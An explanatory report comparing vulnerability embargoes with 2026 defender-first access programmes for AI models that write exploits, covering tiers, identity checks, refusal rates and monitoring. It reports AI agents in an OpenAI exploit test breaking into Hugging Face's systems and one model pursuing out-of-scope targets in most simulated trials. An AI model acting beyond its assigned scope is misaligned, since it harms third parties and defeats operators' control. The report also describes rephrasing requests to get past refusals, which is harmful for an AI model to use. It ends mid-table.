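# Early access for defenders to AI models that can attack software, judged against the history of vulnerability embargoes

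## Background: software flaws, embargoes and models that can attack

A vulnerability embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw in software or hardware secret for a limited time, usually between the researcher who found the flaw and the companies whose products contain it. They tell nobody else until repairs are ready, and then they publish together. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic similarly restricted access to a model it had trained, which could find flaws and write attacks on them with little human help, by offering it only to selected defenders. Both practices aim to give defenders a head start, a period in which they have knowledge or a capability that most attackers lack.

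### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability ("flaw" for short) is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, counts any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a security policy, even an unwritten one, so a badly chosen default setting can qualify as well as a programming mistake. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), submitted to the US Senate by a CERT/CC analyst, calls the supply of flaws effectively unlimited and cites two counts for 2017, one of 14,650 and one of more than 20,000.

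An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading passwords or taking control of the machine. Some flaws never lead to a working exploit. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. It protects a machine only after somebody installs it.

Many people install updates late, often with good reason. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, lists some of the causes. Testing an update takes staff and time, and the update may break something that worked. The vendor may have shipped bad updates before. The maker may no longer patch an old version, and some users do not know that a product they run contains the faulty component.

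Meanwhile, the patch reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old version with the new and work back to the weakness. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* says that hundreds of people, probably thousands, routinely read the public code changes of open-source projects for signs of a security fix, and that others take apart the patches of companies like Apple and Microsoft. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model turned a public fix into a working exploit unaided, a job that had taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. The paper advises defenders to install patches faster.

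Some attackers do not need a patch to read. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, which means that exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch. (The average can only include flaws that somebody did exploit, so it gives no rate for flaws in general.)

If a vendor tries to avoid all this by repairing the flaw without mentioning it, people who read patches can still find the "silent fix", and users have no reason to hurry to install it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises vendors against silent fixes and repeats CERT/CC's warning that users are far less likely to install them widely.

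### The phases of coordinated disclosure

Under the usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the two sides publish later by agreement. In a survey cited by FIRST, 92% of about 400 researchers followed some form of this procedure, and 4% published everything immediately. The argument for immediate publication is that attackers may already know of the flaw and be using it, in which case secrecy keeps only the victims uninformed.

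CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into steps and assigns each to a role. A finder, who may be an academic, a hobbyist or a company's own employee, discovers the flaw. The finder then reports it to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the product, or to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors. To validate the report, the vendor checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against other waiting reports. If the report is valid, the vendor writes and tests a patch, or at least a workaround, and the finder may confirm that it works. The next step is publication. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the vendor and the finder disclose simultaneously, so that users get the warning and the remedy together.

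The embargo is the time between the report of a flaw and its publication. By convention, finders publish after 90 days if no patch has come sooner, a practice that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May calls longstanding.

CERT/CC adds a last phase, deployment, which the operator carries out. The operator is the hospital, bank or household that runs the product. Others find, report, check and fix the flaw on the operator's behalf and without its knowledge, and the operator normally first hears of the flaw from the published advisory.

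### One library, two vendors

An invented case shows why anyone would accept this. Two companies, Alder and Birch, build the same small software library for unpacking compressed files into their products. Alder sells an email program, and Birch sells a records system to hospitals. A researcher discovers that a specially made file lets an attacker take over any machine on which the library unpacks it. The library's maintainers write a fix within a week and pass it on privately. Alder can add the fix to its email program by day 10. Birch has to test every change against hospital equipment, so it needs until day 60.

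Suppose Alder ships its patch on day 10. Its customers install the patch and are safe. Attackers compare the old and new versions of the email program, see that the change is in the library, look for other products that contain that library, and find Birch's. For 50 days, the hospitals run a system with a flaw that attackers understand and Birch cannot yet fix. FIRST warns vendors of this effect, and jericho.blog gives it as the reason for an embargo when a flaw affects two vendors' products.

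Under an embargo, Alder holds its finished patch until day 60 and both companies publish on the same morning. This helps the hospitals but leaves Alder's customers exposed for 50 days to a flaw that Alder can already fix. Administrators could block compressed attachments, disconnect machines that don't need to be online, or watch the logs for intruders, but they won't know to do so until the embargo ends. If a criminal independently finds the flaw on day 20, every customer of both companies is open to attack without having been warned.

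When is the trade worth making? Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of Alder's and Birch's customers. Let *r* be the chance that attackers have the flaw during those 50 days if Alder publishes early, and *q* the chance that they have it if everyone keeps quiet. Assume, generously, that customers install patches at once, and that attackers who have the flaw hit everyone still exposed. Early publication then produces *r* × *B* victims on average, and the embargo produces *q* × (*A* + *B*). The embargo does less harm when

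*q* / *r* < *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If the companies are the same size, secrecy has to cut the attackers' chance by more than half. If Alder has nine customers for each one of Birch's, secrecy has to cut the chance to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Counting a hospital as worth more than an email user moves the threshold back in the embargo's favour. Better tools for reading patches raise *r*, which strengthens the case for an embargo, while better tools for finding flaws raise *q*, which weakens it. AI models do both, which is part of why people disagree about whether embargoes have a future.

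A vendor can also take a middle course and announce that a fix is coming without describing the flaw. On 28 April 2016 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave notice that a release on 3 May would fix several serious flaws, so users and other vendors had five days to get people and test machines ready. FIRST recommends that vendors consider such notices, but they carry some risk. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* points out that merely knowing a certain component has a flaw can be enough for a determined person to find it. A public notice of "an urgent update to the file-unpacking library" would tell Birch's enemies which component to search.

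### From two parties to many

Alder's dilemma doesn't arise when there is only one finder and one vendor, because the vendor can release the patch when it is ready without harming another company's customers. Manion told the Senate in July 2018, six months after the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre became public, that this two-party disclosure was "largely a solved problem" but that multi-party disclosure "remains unsolved". By "solved" he meant that established procedures exist and usually lead to a result both sides can accept. Finders still sometimes struggle to reach the right person at a company or to get an answer.

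No schedule suits everyone. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* says that a coordinator will almost certainly either miss an affected vendor or have one ready to publish before the rest. Sometimes the coordinator must choose to leave a vendor out. If a company's policy is to publish quickly, telling it early endangers the other vendors' customers, and telling it late leaves its own customers waiting. Manion thought the hard part was nearly always coordinating people and organisations with different motives and amounts of time, and seldom the technical details.

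In a vertical supply chain, one party writes the fix and many others have to ship it. The file-unpacking library's maintainers write its fix, and Alder and Birch are downstream vendors, which build their products on someone else's component and must pass its fixes on. Real chains are longer. A fix to a library inside Android, the phone operating system, might have to go from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer, then to the network carrier, and finally to the phone. CERT/CC observes that each extra step lowers the odds that the fix arrives in time, or at all.

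Downstream vendors can also miss a fix that is already public. The OpenSSL maintainers fixed one flaw in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a security problem until May 2016. FIRST notes that vendors who had adopted the whole new release were safe from the flaw eleven months before those who copied only the changes labelled as security fixes.

In a horizontal chain, many vendors have made the same mistake separately, and each must write its own fix. This happens when the error lies in a shared design, such as the published rules of a network protocol, or when programmers copy the same faulty example from a book. CERT/CC still ranks a 2002 case of this type, in a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex it has handled. In another case, it found more than 23,000 Android apps that left encrypted connections open to interception, and dealt with thousands of vendors.

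Horizontal flaws are easy to overlook, because the first vendor to fix one may not consider that its rivals' products could have it too. In 2001 someone noticed httpoxy, a flaw in a common way for web servers to run programs, and others found it again over the years. According to FIRST, nobody checked the other products that worked the same way until an exploit turned up in real use in 2016, and the search then led to 14 separate entries in the public catalogue of flaws.

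During an embargo, downstream vendors in a vertical chain can, in principle, learn of the flaw late, once a fix is finished. In a horizontal chain, every vendor must write its own fix and so needs the details from the start, which spreads full knowledge of the flaw widely and early. Many cases are horizontal at the top and vertical below, with several original vendors each supplying their own chain.

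### Models that can attack and defend

A dual-use model is an AI model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The two uses are hard to separate because a defender who wants to repair a program has to find the flaw, understand it and show that it is real, often by triggering it, which is also most of an attacker's work. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic's model became able to attack software through general gains in coding, reasoning and working alone, not through training specifically for attacks. The same gains made it better at patching. Security researchers once worried that fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs until it crashes, would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will also eventually help defenders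 more than attackers, but say that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

The main change in April 2026 was in AI models' ability to exploit software flaws. Anthropic's previous model was good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. In several hundred attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this skill as one of the primary reasons for not releasing the model generally. Anthropic instead gave it to selected companies and maintainers of important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment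 to using them safely, and that defenders should find and fix what flaws they could before then.

A defender-first release gives vetted defenders a dual-use model before the public, or with fewer restrictions. Its reasoning is close to that of Alder and Birch. A few parties get something early, and everyone else's wait is supposed to leave them safer. Embargoes have a long record of sometimes achieving that and sometimes failing. Do defender-first releases have the same strengths and faults?

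## How defender-first access to AI models works

An access programme is the set of rules, checks and technical limits a developer uses to carry out a defender-first release. OpenAI started one in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April. In both, the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and members use it over the internet without receiving a copy. The developer can therefore decide how much help each member gets and change that decision later.

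### Differential access

AI policy researchers worked out the general idea in 2025 and named it differential access, which means shaping who can use AI systems with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers already trained their models to refuse requests for malicious software. But they tended to decide what to block based on what a criminal could do with a skill, without considering whether a hospital or a software maintainer could use it safely. Refusing everyone can leave defenders without these skills while attackers turn to openly published models, steal a better one or, if they work for a government, build their own.

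The framework has three strategies, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. Under "promote access", the developer makes a low-risk model widely available, perhaps for anyone to download, and encourages defenders to adopt it with subsidies or early trials. Under "manage access", the developer checks who its customers are and gives different users different capabilities. Under "deny by default", it gives access only to a select few users after rigorous vetting and monitors them continuously. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments may use the model. Other defenders can still benefit, because whoever holds the model can attack their systems at their request and tell them what to fix.

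A developer chooses a strategy by considering the model's abilities, how well a defender could use and guard it, and how many other people depend on that defender's security. A small business with no security staff might not get access itself, but benefit when the company that makes its software gets access.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions until it published the full one that November. OpenAI staged that release mainly by model size, whereas the 2026 programmes decide access by who the user is.

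### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Nobody else could use the model in any form. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The partners used the model to search their own code for flaws, and many later used it to write patches and check new code before release.

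On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this strong. Anthropic was not ready to offer the model to any customer, because a general release would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. The company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards.

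A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic split its next model in two. Claude Fable 5 went on general release, and Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved defenders. What had changed in a week? Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a way of making the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. The safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model instead. Anthropic had, in effect, got round the problem by giving up precision, since a filter that blocks nearly all security work doesn't have to tell a defender from a thief. (A US government directive interrupted access to both models later in June.)

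Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security professionals. On 6 October it rebuilt the programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the change as a merger of Glasswing and the older programme.

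Two of the tiers are for people who attack systems professionally. In a penetration test, a system's owner has someone break in to find its weak points. A red team is a group that does this work, often by imitating a particular enemy. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Daily security operations, responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
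| Typical member | Security team, open-source maintainer, independent researcher | Penetration-testing firm, in-house red team | Team testing flight systems, power grids or transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

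Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most companies that run a power grid and want to defend it. It reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, together with the US government.

All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that make a service unavailable, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last rule doesn't apply to attackers who hide their intent. Approval changes the safeguards only for computer security, so a member who asks about dangerous biology meets the same safeguards as anyone else.

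### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme started two months before Glasswing and, unlike Glasswing, with a model meant for ordinary customers, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was then OpenAI's best at cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* on 5 February 2026, pairing stronger safeguards for all users with a trial of looser ones for trusted defenders.

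On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI added more levels of verification. Users who passed the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted how the two companies responded to similar risks. Anthropic limited its model to a few dozen organisations, whereas OpenAI was trying to get its tools to many defenders and keep criminals out.

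By May there were three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and testing patches. A smaller group that passed stronger checks got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration tests and red teaming.

OpenAI reorganised the scheme on 10 August under the name Daybreak, with a tier called Blue for most defenders and one called Red for those who need to write exploits or attack systems with permission. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red members. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to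 strengthen the safeguards. When Astra came out in September, Daybreak organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A head start of days is too short for much patching, and approved users gained a more lasting advantage from what they could ask the model to do.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, at first for a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI now has a rather intricate set of rules about which tier unlocks which model:

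| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

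Individuals can apply only for Blue. An independent researcher who joins Daybreak therefore gets looser safeguards on several older models, but has the same access to Astra as the general public. OpenAI planned in *Path to Astra* (2026) to open Astra's advanced security work to a few testers and then to Blue members. So far it has done so only for Blue members whose organisation also holds Red approval. At Anthropic, by contrast, the same researcher can use Mythos once admitted to Defense Access, though not to write attack tools.

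### Why the same request gets different answers

A request for a working exploit looks the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or a thief. The developer has to decide whether to answer based on who is likely to be asking, and checking identities changes how likely it is that the person is a defender.

Suppose that helping one attacker does as much harm as helping 1,000 defenders does good. Answering a request is then worthwhile only if defenders outnumber attackers by more than 1,000 to 1 among the people who send it. If the ratio among the general public is 200 to 1, the developer should refuse everyone. Now suppose the developer checks identities, and the check passes every defender but only one attacker in 20. The ratio among those who pass is 4,000 to 1, so the developer should answer them.

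Helping one attacker take over a power station might do as much harm as helping 100,000 defenders does good. A check that is enough for less dangerous requests would then be too weak, so the developer would need a stricter check and a smaller group of users. This comparison leaves out the honest people whom a strict check turns away. It also counts only the harm that the model adds, which is smaller if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

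OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ by access level. A user asks for an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to confirm that a fix has worked. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declines and offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes a deliberately vulnerable test server, a working exploit for it, and instructions.

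The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 now refuses even the verified defender, and suggests ways to check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber breaks into the site, which was actually a test service, and reports its operating system. The published request contains only an instruction and an address, with no evidence that the user has permission to attack the site. At this level of access, OpenAI relies on its earlier vetting, the user's promise to stay within the law, and monitoring.

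The refusals have two sources. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and it also screens traffic with filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, which can stop a request that the main model would have answered. The developer can switch the filters off for one customer, but to remove a trained refusal it normally has to train another version of the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often different versions completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. Out of every 200 such requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 3, and Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters, completed 4. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed about 115 and GPT-5.6-Cyber 190. Nearly all the refusals of these requests therefore came from the model's training rather than the filters.

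OpenAI built the test from the kind of work that Blue is not meant for, so the figures don't make Blue useless, or show how often its members meet refusals in everyday defence. They also measure whether a model will do the work, not how well it does it. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. It tried to make GPT-5.6-Cyber more skilled as well, with mixed results. The model beat Sol on one test of turning known flaws into exploits, but scored lower at finding and reporting flaws in a codebase, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

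Members of these programmes have thus received two different advantages. In April, Glasswing's partners had a model far better at writing exploits than Anthropic's earlier ones, before the public had anything like it. Since Fable 5 and Astra went on general release, the public has had models of the same class, and members' main advantage has been permission to use them for security work. The advantage of early access ends when a comparable model comes out, but the advantage of permission can last as long as the developer keeps its safeguards in place.

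### Keeping access with the people approved

A thief can get past identity checks by stealing an approved account, and outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in April despite its small membership. Much of the rulebook therefore covers passwords, keys and office computers.

Anthropic requires members of Defense Access to log in with a second proof of identity besides a password. Members must also replace their API keys, the secret codes their programs use to access the model, at least every seven days so that a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require a login method that resists phishing, so that a fake login page cannot capture a member's login and reuse it, and will ban long-lived keys.

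The upper tiers already require the stronger login, along with company email accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login and protection against malicious software on every device. Anthropic's instructions for these two tiers call for new API keys every seven days in one place, but say in another that API keys must be off.

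Some of these rules are enforced automatically. An administrator has to assign the access to a separate workspace, which stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. Every administrator counts towards the total. Anthropic trusts organisations to follow other rules. The organisation attests that it checks its employees' backgrounds and controls their devices, and an in-house red team confirms that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

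Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse and have people review what its automatic systems flag. This is awkward for some defenders, because the data may include unfixed flaws in their own products. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join without data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a way for eligible organisations to keep the records in cloud storage they control. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

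From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login protection. From 1 September, it required every individual in Daybreak to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. An administrator must enable the looser safeguards for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users of recent models must also turn on a switch. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup first, and programs can reach the model only from approved internet addresses.

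An honest member with a well-guarded account can still cause harm if the model does something nobody asked for. During an internal OpenAI test of exploit-writing, for example, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later simulated that test, using the hardest tasks and adding tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

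OpenAI advises members to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the newest model to stay within the scope that researchers set. But this protection depends on an accurate description of the scope, and a member who lists somebody else's network as an authorised target defeats it.

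### Serving clients without sharing the model

Most organisations will never join an access programme. Many buy their security from specialist firms, and a single member firm could use the model to protect thousands of clients. But if the firm let clients send requests straight to the model, they could use it without the developer vetting them. Both developers therefore limit ordinary membership to internal work and require firms to apply separately to serve clients.

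Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product. In a "managed service", the firm's staff use the model and review the finished report or patch before giving it to the client. In a "constrained product", the client uses software built for a particular defensive task but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. Selling any service without approval is grounds for removal.

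The reasoning is that direct conversation is the most dangerous form of access, because a malicious user can keep rephrasing a request until the model complies. Someone who can only press a button and receive a patch has much less opportunity to do this. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own product, Claude Security, on 21 August. A business customer selects code for Mythos 5 to scan and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch, and the scan doesn't let the customer use Mythos for anything else.

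OpenAI made a similar change that month. It allowed companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build its models into their products and services (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists other consulting and security firms in its partner programme, including Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC.

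Both companies also subsidise defenders' access to their models. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models, so volunteer maintainers can get the results without managing keys and workspaces.

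Giving users only a model's finished outputs is safer than letting them converse with it openly, but attackers can still exploit those outputs. An attacker could submit the public code of a widely used open-source program as if it were their own and get a valuable list of unfixed flaws. Anthropic says that Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns, but that condition is hard to check for open-source software, which anyone may copy.

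## Keeping a secret compared with restricting a tool

People who follow vulnerability disclosure soon treated Project Glasswing as part of their subject. The May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, called it a "frontier-model coordinated-disclosure arrangement" and reported that Ireland's national cybersecurity centre had endorsed limited release as responsible. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues made the fullest argument for the comparison in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). An embargo creates an information gap, because defenders know of a flaw and attackers don't. Early access to a model creates a capability gap, where both sides may be hunting for the same flaws but defenders have the better tool.

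flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?*, a critical blog post, objects that responsible disclosure exists to stop people from using knowledge of flaws for commercial or political advantage. A developer that sells a model and picks its first users certainly has a commercial interest. But companies on embargo lists also compete with companies that are not, so this is a fair worry about both practices and doesn't separate them.

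For the lessons of embargoes to apply to models, the two practices would need to share four features:

1. They give a limited group a lead over attackers.
2. The lead helps other people only if members turn it into protection for them.
3. Members lose the lead if an outsider gets the protected thing.
4. The lead ends at a point that people can foresee.

A well-run embargo fits this description. An access programme fits parts of it much better than others.

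### A lead over attackers

Glasswing's first members had a better tool, Mythos Preview, than anyone outside the group. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model writes exploits in controlled conditions, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, the strongest public American models of that spring scored about 40, and a leading Chinese model scored 21.4 (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

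Outsiders therefore had tools, though not the best ones, whereas in an embargo an outsider either knows of the flaw or doesn't. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) points out that a security company, Aisle, reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with small public models. However, according to jericho.blog, Aisle gave those models code it already knew to be faulty, which is much easier than searching a whole program.

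Why would a better tool give defenders a head start? In Landolt and colleagues' model, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for all customers to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each step has some chance of success in a given week, and better AI raises that chance. For a single flaw, and leaving aside exploits that attackers work out from the patch, their estimates imply these average times:

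| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6, the older model | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides speeds up both but doubles the attacker's lead over the patch, from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets the model, the patch comes before the attack.

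The numbers illustrate a mechanism but are a poor basis for forecasts. Landolt and colleagues got them by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and interpret test results. The researchers also treat defenders as one group that gets the model all at once, whereas real programmes leave most defenders out.

### Protection for people outside

An honest vendor that learns of an embargoed flaw has one obvious use for the knowledge, which is to fix the flaw for all its customers. A model has many uses, and some protect only the member. A bank might use it only to search its own network, while a software maker that uses it to repair a product protects everyone who installs the update. The researchers who coined "differential access" argued in Lawfare that defenders also need money and staff, and that somebody has to decide which defenders need help first.

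flyingpenguin complained that Anthropic's launch documents measured how well the model attacked and never how fast anyone made repairs. Mosk has since supplied some figures, by comparing Glasswing's 12 launch partners and IBM with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those firms, members more than doubled the number of flaws they published, an increase of about 36 a month each, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

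Outside researchers, who search companies' products for flaws in return for rewards, also changed which software they searched. Those who had worked only on members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese companies. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached software that the model never searched, although part of the decline in reports on members' software may have begun before the launch.

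There is fairly good evidence that members used their access to repair flaws, but none yet that the repairs reduced attacks. Members published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share of flaws exploited fell because members were publishing many more that nobody was attacking. Mosk expects any fall in the number exploited to come later, since attackers had largely prepared that summer's exploits before April. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the patches.

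### How the lead is lost, and how it ends

If an embargoed flaw becomes public, CERT/CC considers the embargo moot and tells everyone involved to publish whatever advice they have. If an outsider gains access to a restricted model, the damage depends on the kind of access. Someone with a stolen password can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account, but someone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on their own machines indefinitely.

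An embargo normally has an agreed end date, even if the parties argue over it. A lead in capability ends when outsiders get a comparable model, and members of an early-access program can't control when that happens. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, reported that Anthropic expected this within six to eighteen months. The group described Glasswing as a transitional club that would become untenable once the capability was no longer scarce. By November, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model that wrote exploits at about the same rate as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that freely available capabilities had crossed "a critical threshold".

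A writer in SC Media doubted that a head start could have a lasting effect, because programmers keep adding new flaws to software. Even if members found every flaw in today's code, attackers with the same model could look for new ones in next year's code.

### What changes when the protected thing is a tool

The table assumes that the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, as it does in the 2026 programmes.

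| Question | Embargoed flaw | Model in an access programme | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone take it back? | No | Yes, by closing accounts or tightening safeguards | People keep what they know, but members have to ask the developer's machines for each answer |
| Can anyone trace misuse? | Rarely | Often, if the developer keeps records | People can pass on a secret anywhere, but every request goes through one system |
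| How much does it cover? | One flaw, or several related ones | Flaws in any software a member can obtain | A fact describes a particular weakness, while a skill works on new code |
| Whose products does it affect? | Mainly those of vendors on the embargo list | Also those of companies outside the programme | Coordinators look for vendors that have the flaw, while developers choose members by trust and importance |
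| What ends the danger? | A patch, once installed | No single fix | Other code has other flaws, and programmers write new ones |
| What can a dishonest member do? | Exploit or pass on that flaw until users install the patch | Attack many targets, unless safeguards or monitoring prevent it | The tool can itself carry out attacks |

The difference in scope showed up when Anthropic researchers reported a Firefox flaw to Mozilla, the browser's maker. While they were checking and submitting that flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Not every crash is a security flaw, but somebody has to look at each one.

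The developer's control also has limits. Closing an account doesn't delete the exploits its owner has already saved, and some customers are exempt from data retention. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that monitors automatically for misuse but retains no data. The monitoring may still catch abuse as it happens, but investigators would presumably have less to read afterwards.

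### Embargoes inside an access programme

Each flaw that a model finds is a new secret. Somebody has to report it, somebody has to fix it, and everyone who knows about it has to keep quiet until then. An access programme therefore creates thousands of ordinary embargoes.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the possible flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November the count was 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, and nearly two-thirds of those reports had no outside review. It knew of patches for 629, which leaves almost 4,500 reports without a known patch, though some will be false alarms and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone.

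Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company handles these findings. A person normally checks each report, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can. It also tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. On 16 November it shortened most of its deadlines for flaws reported from the start of 2027:

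| Deadline | Until the end of 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
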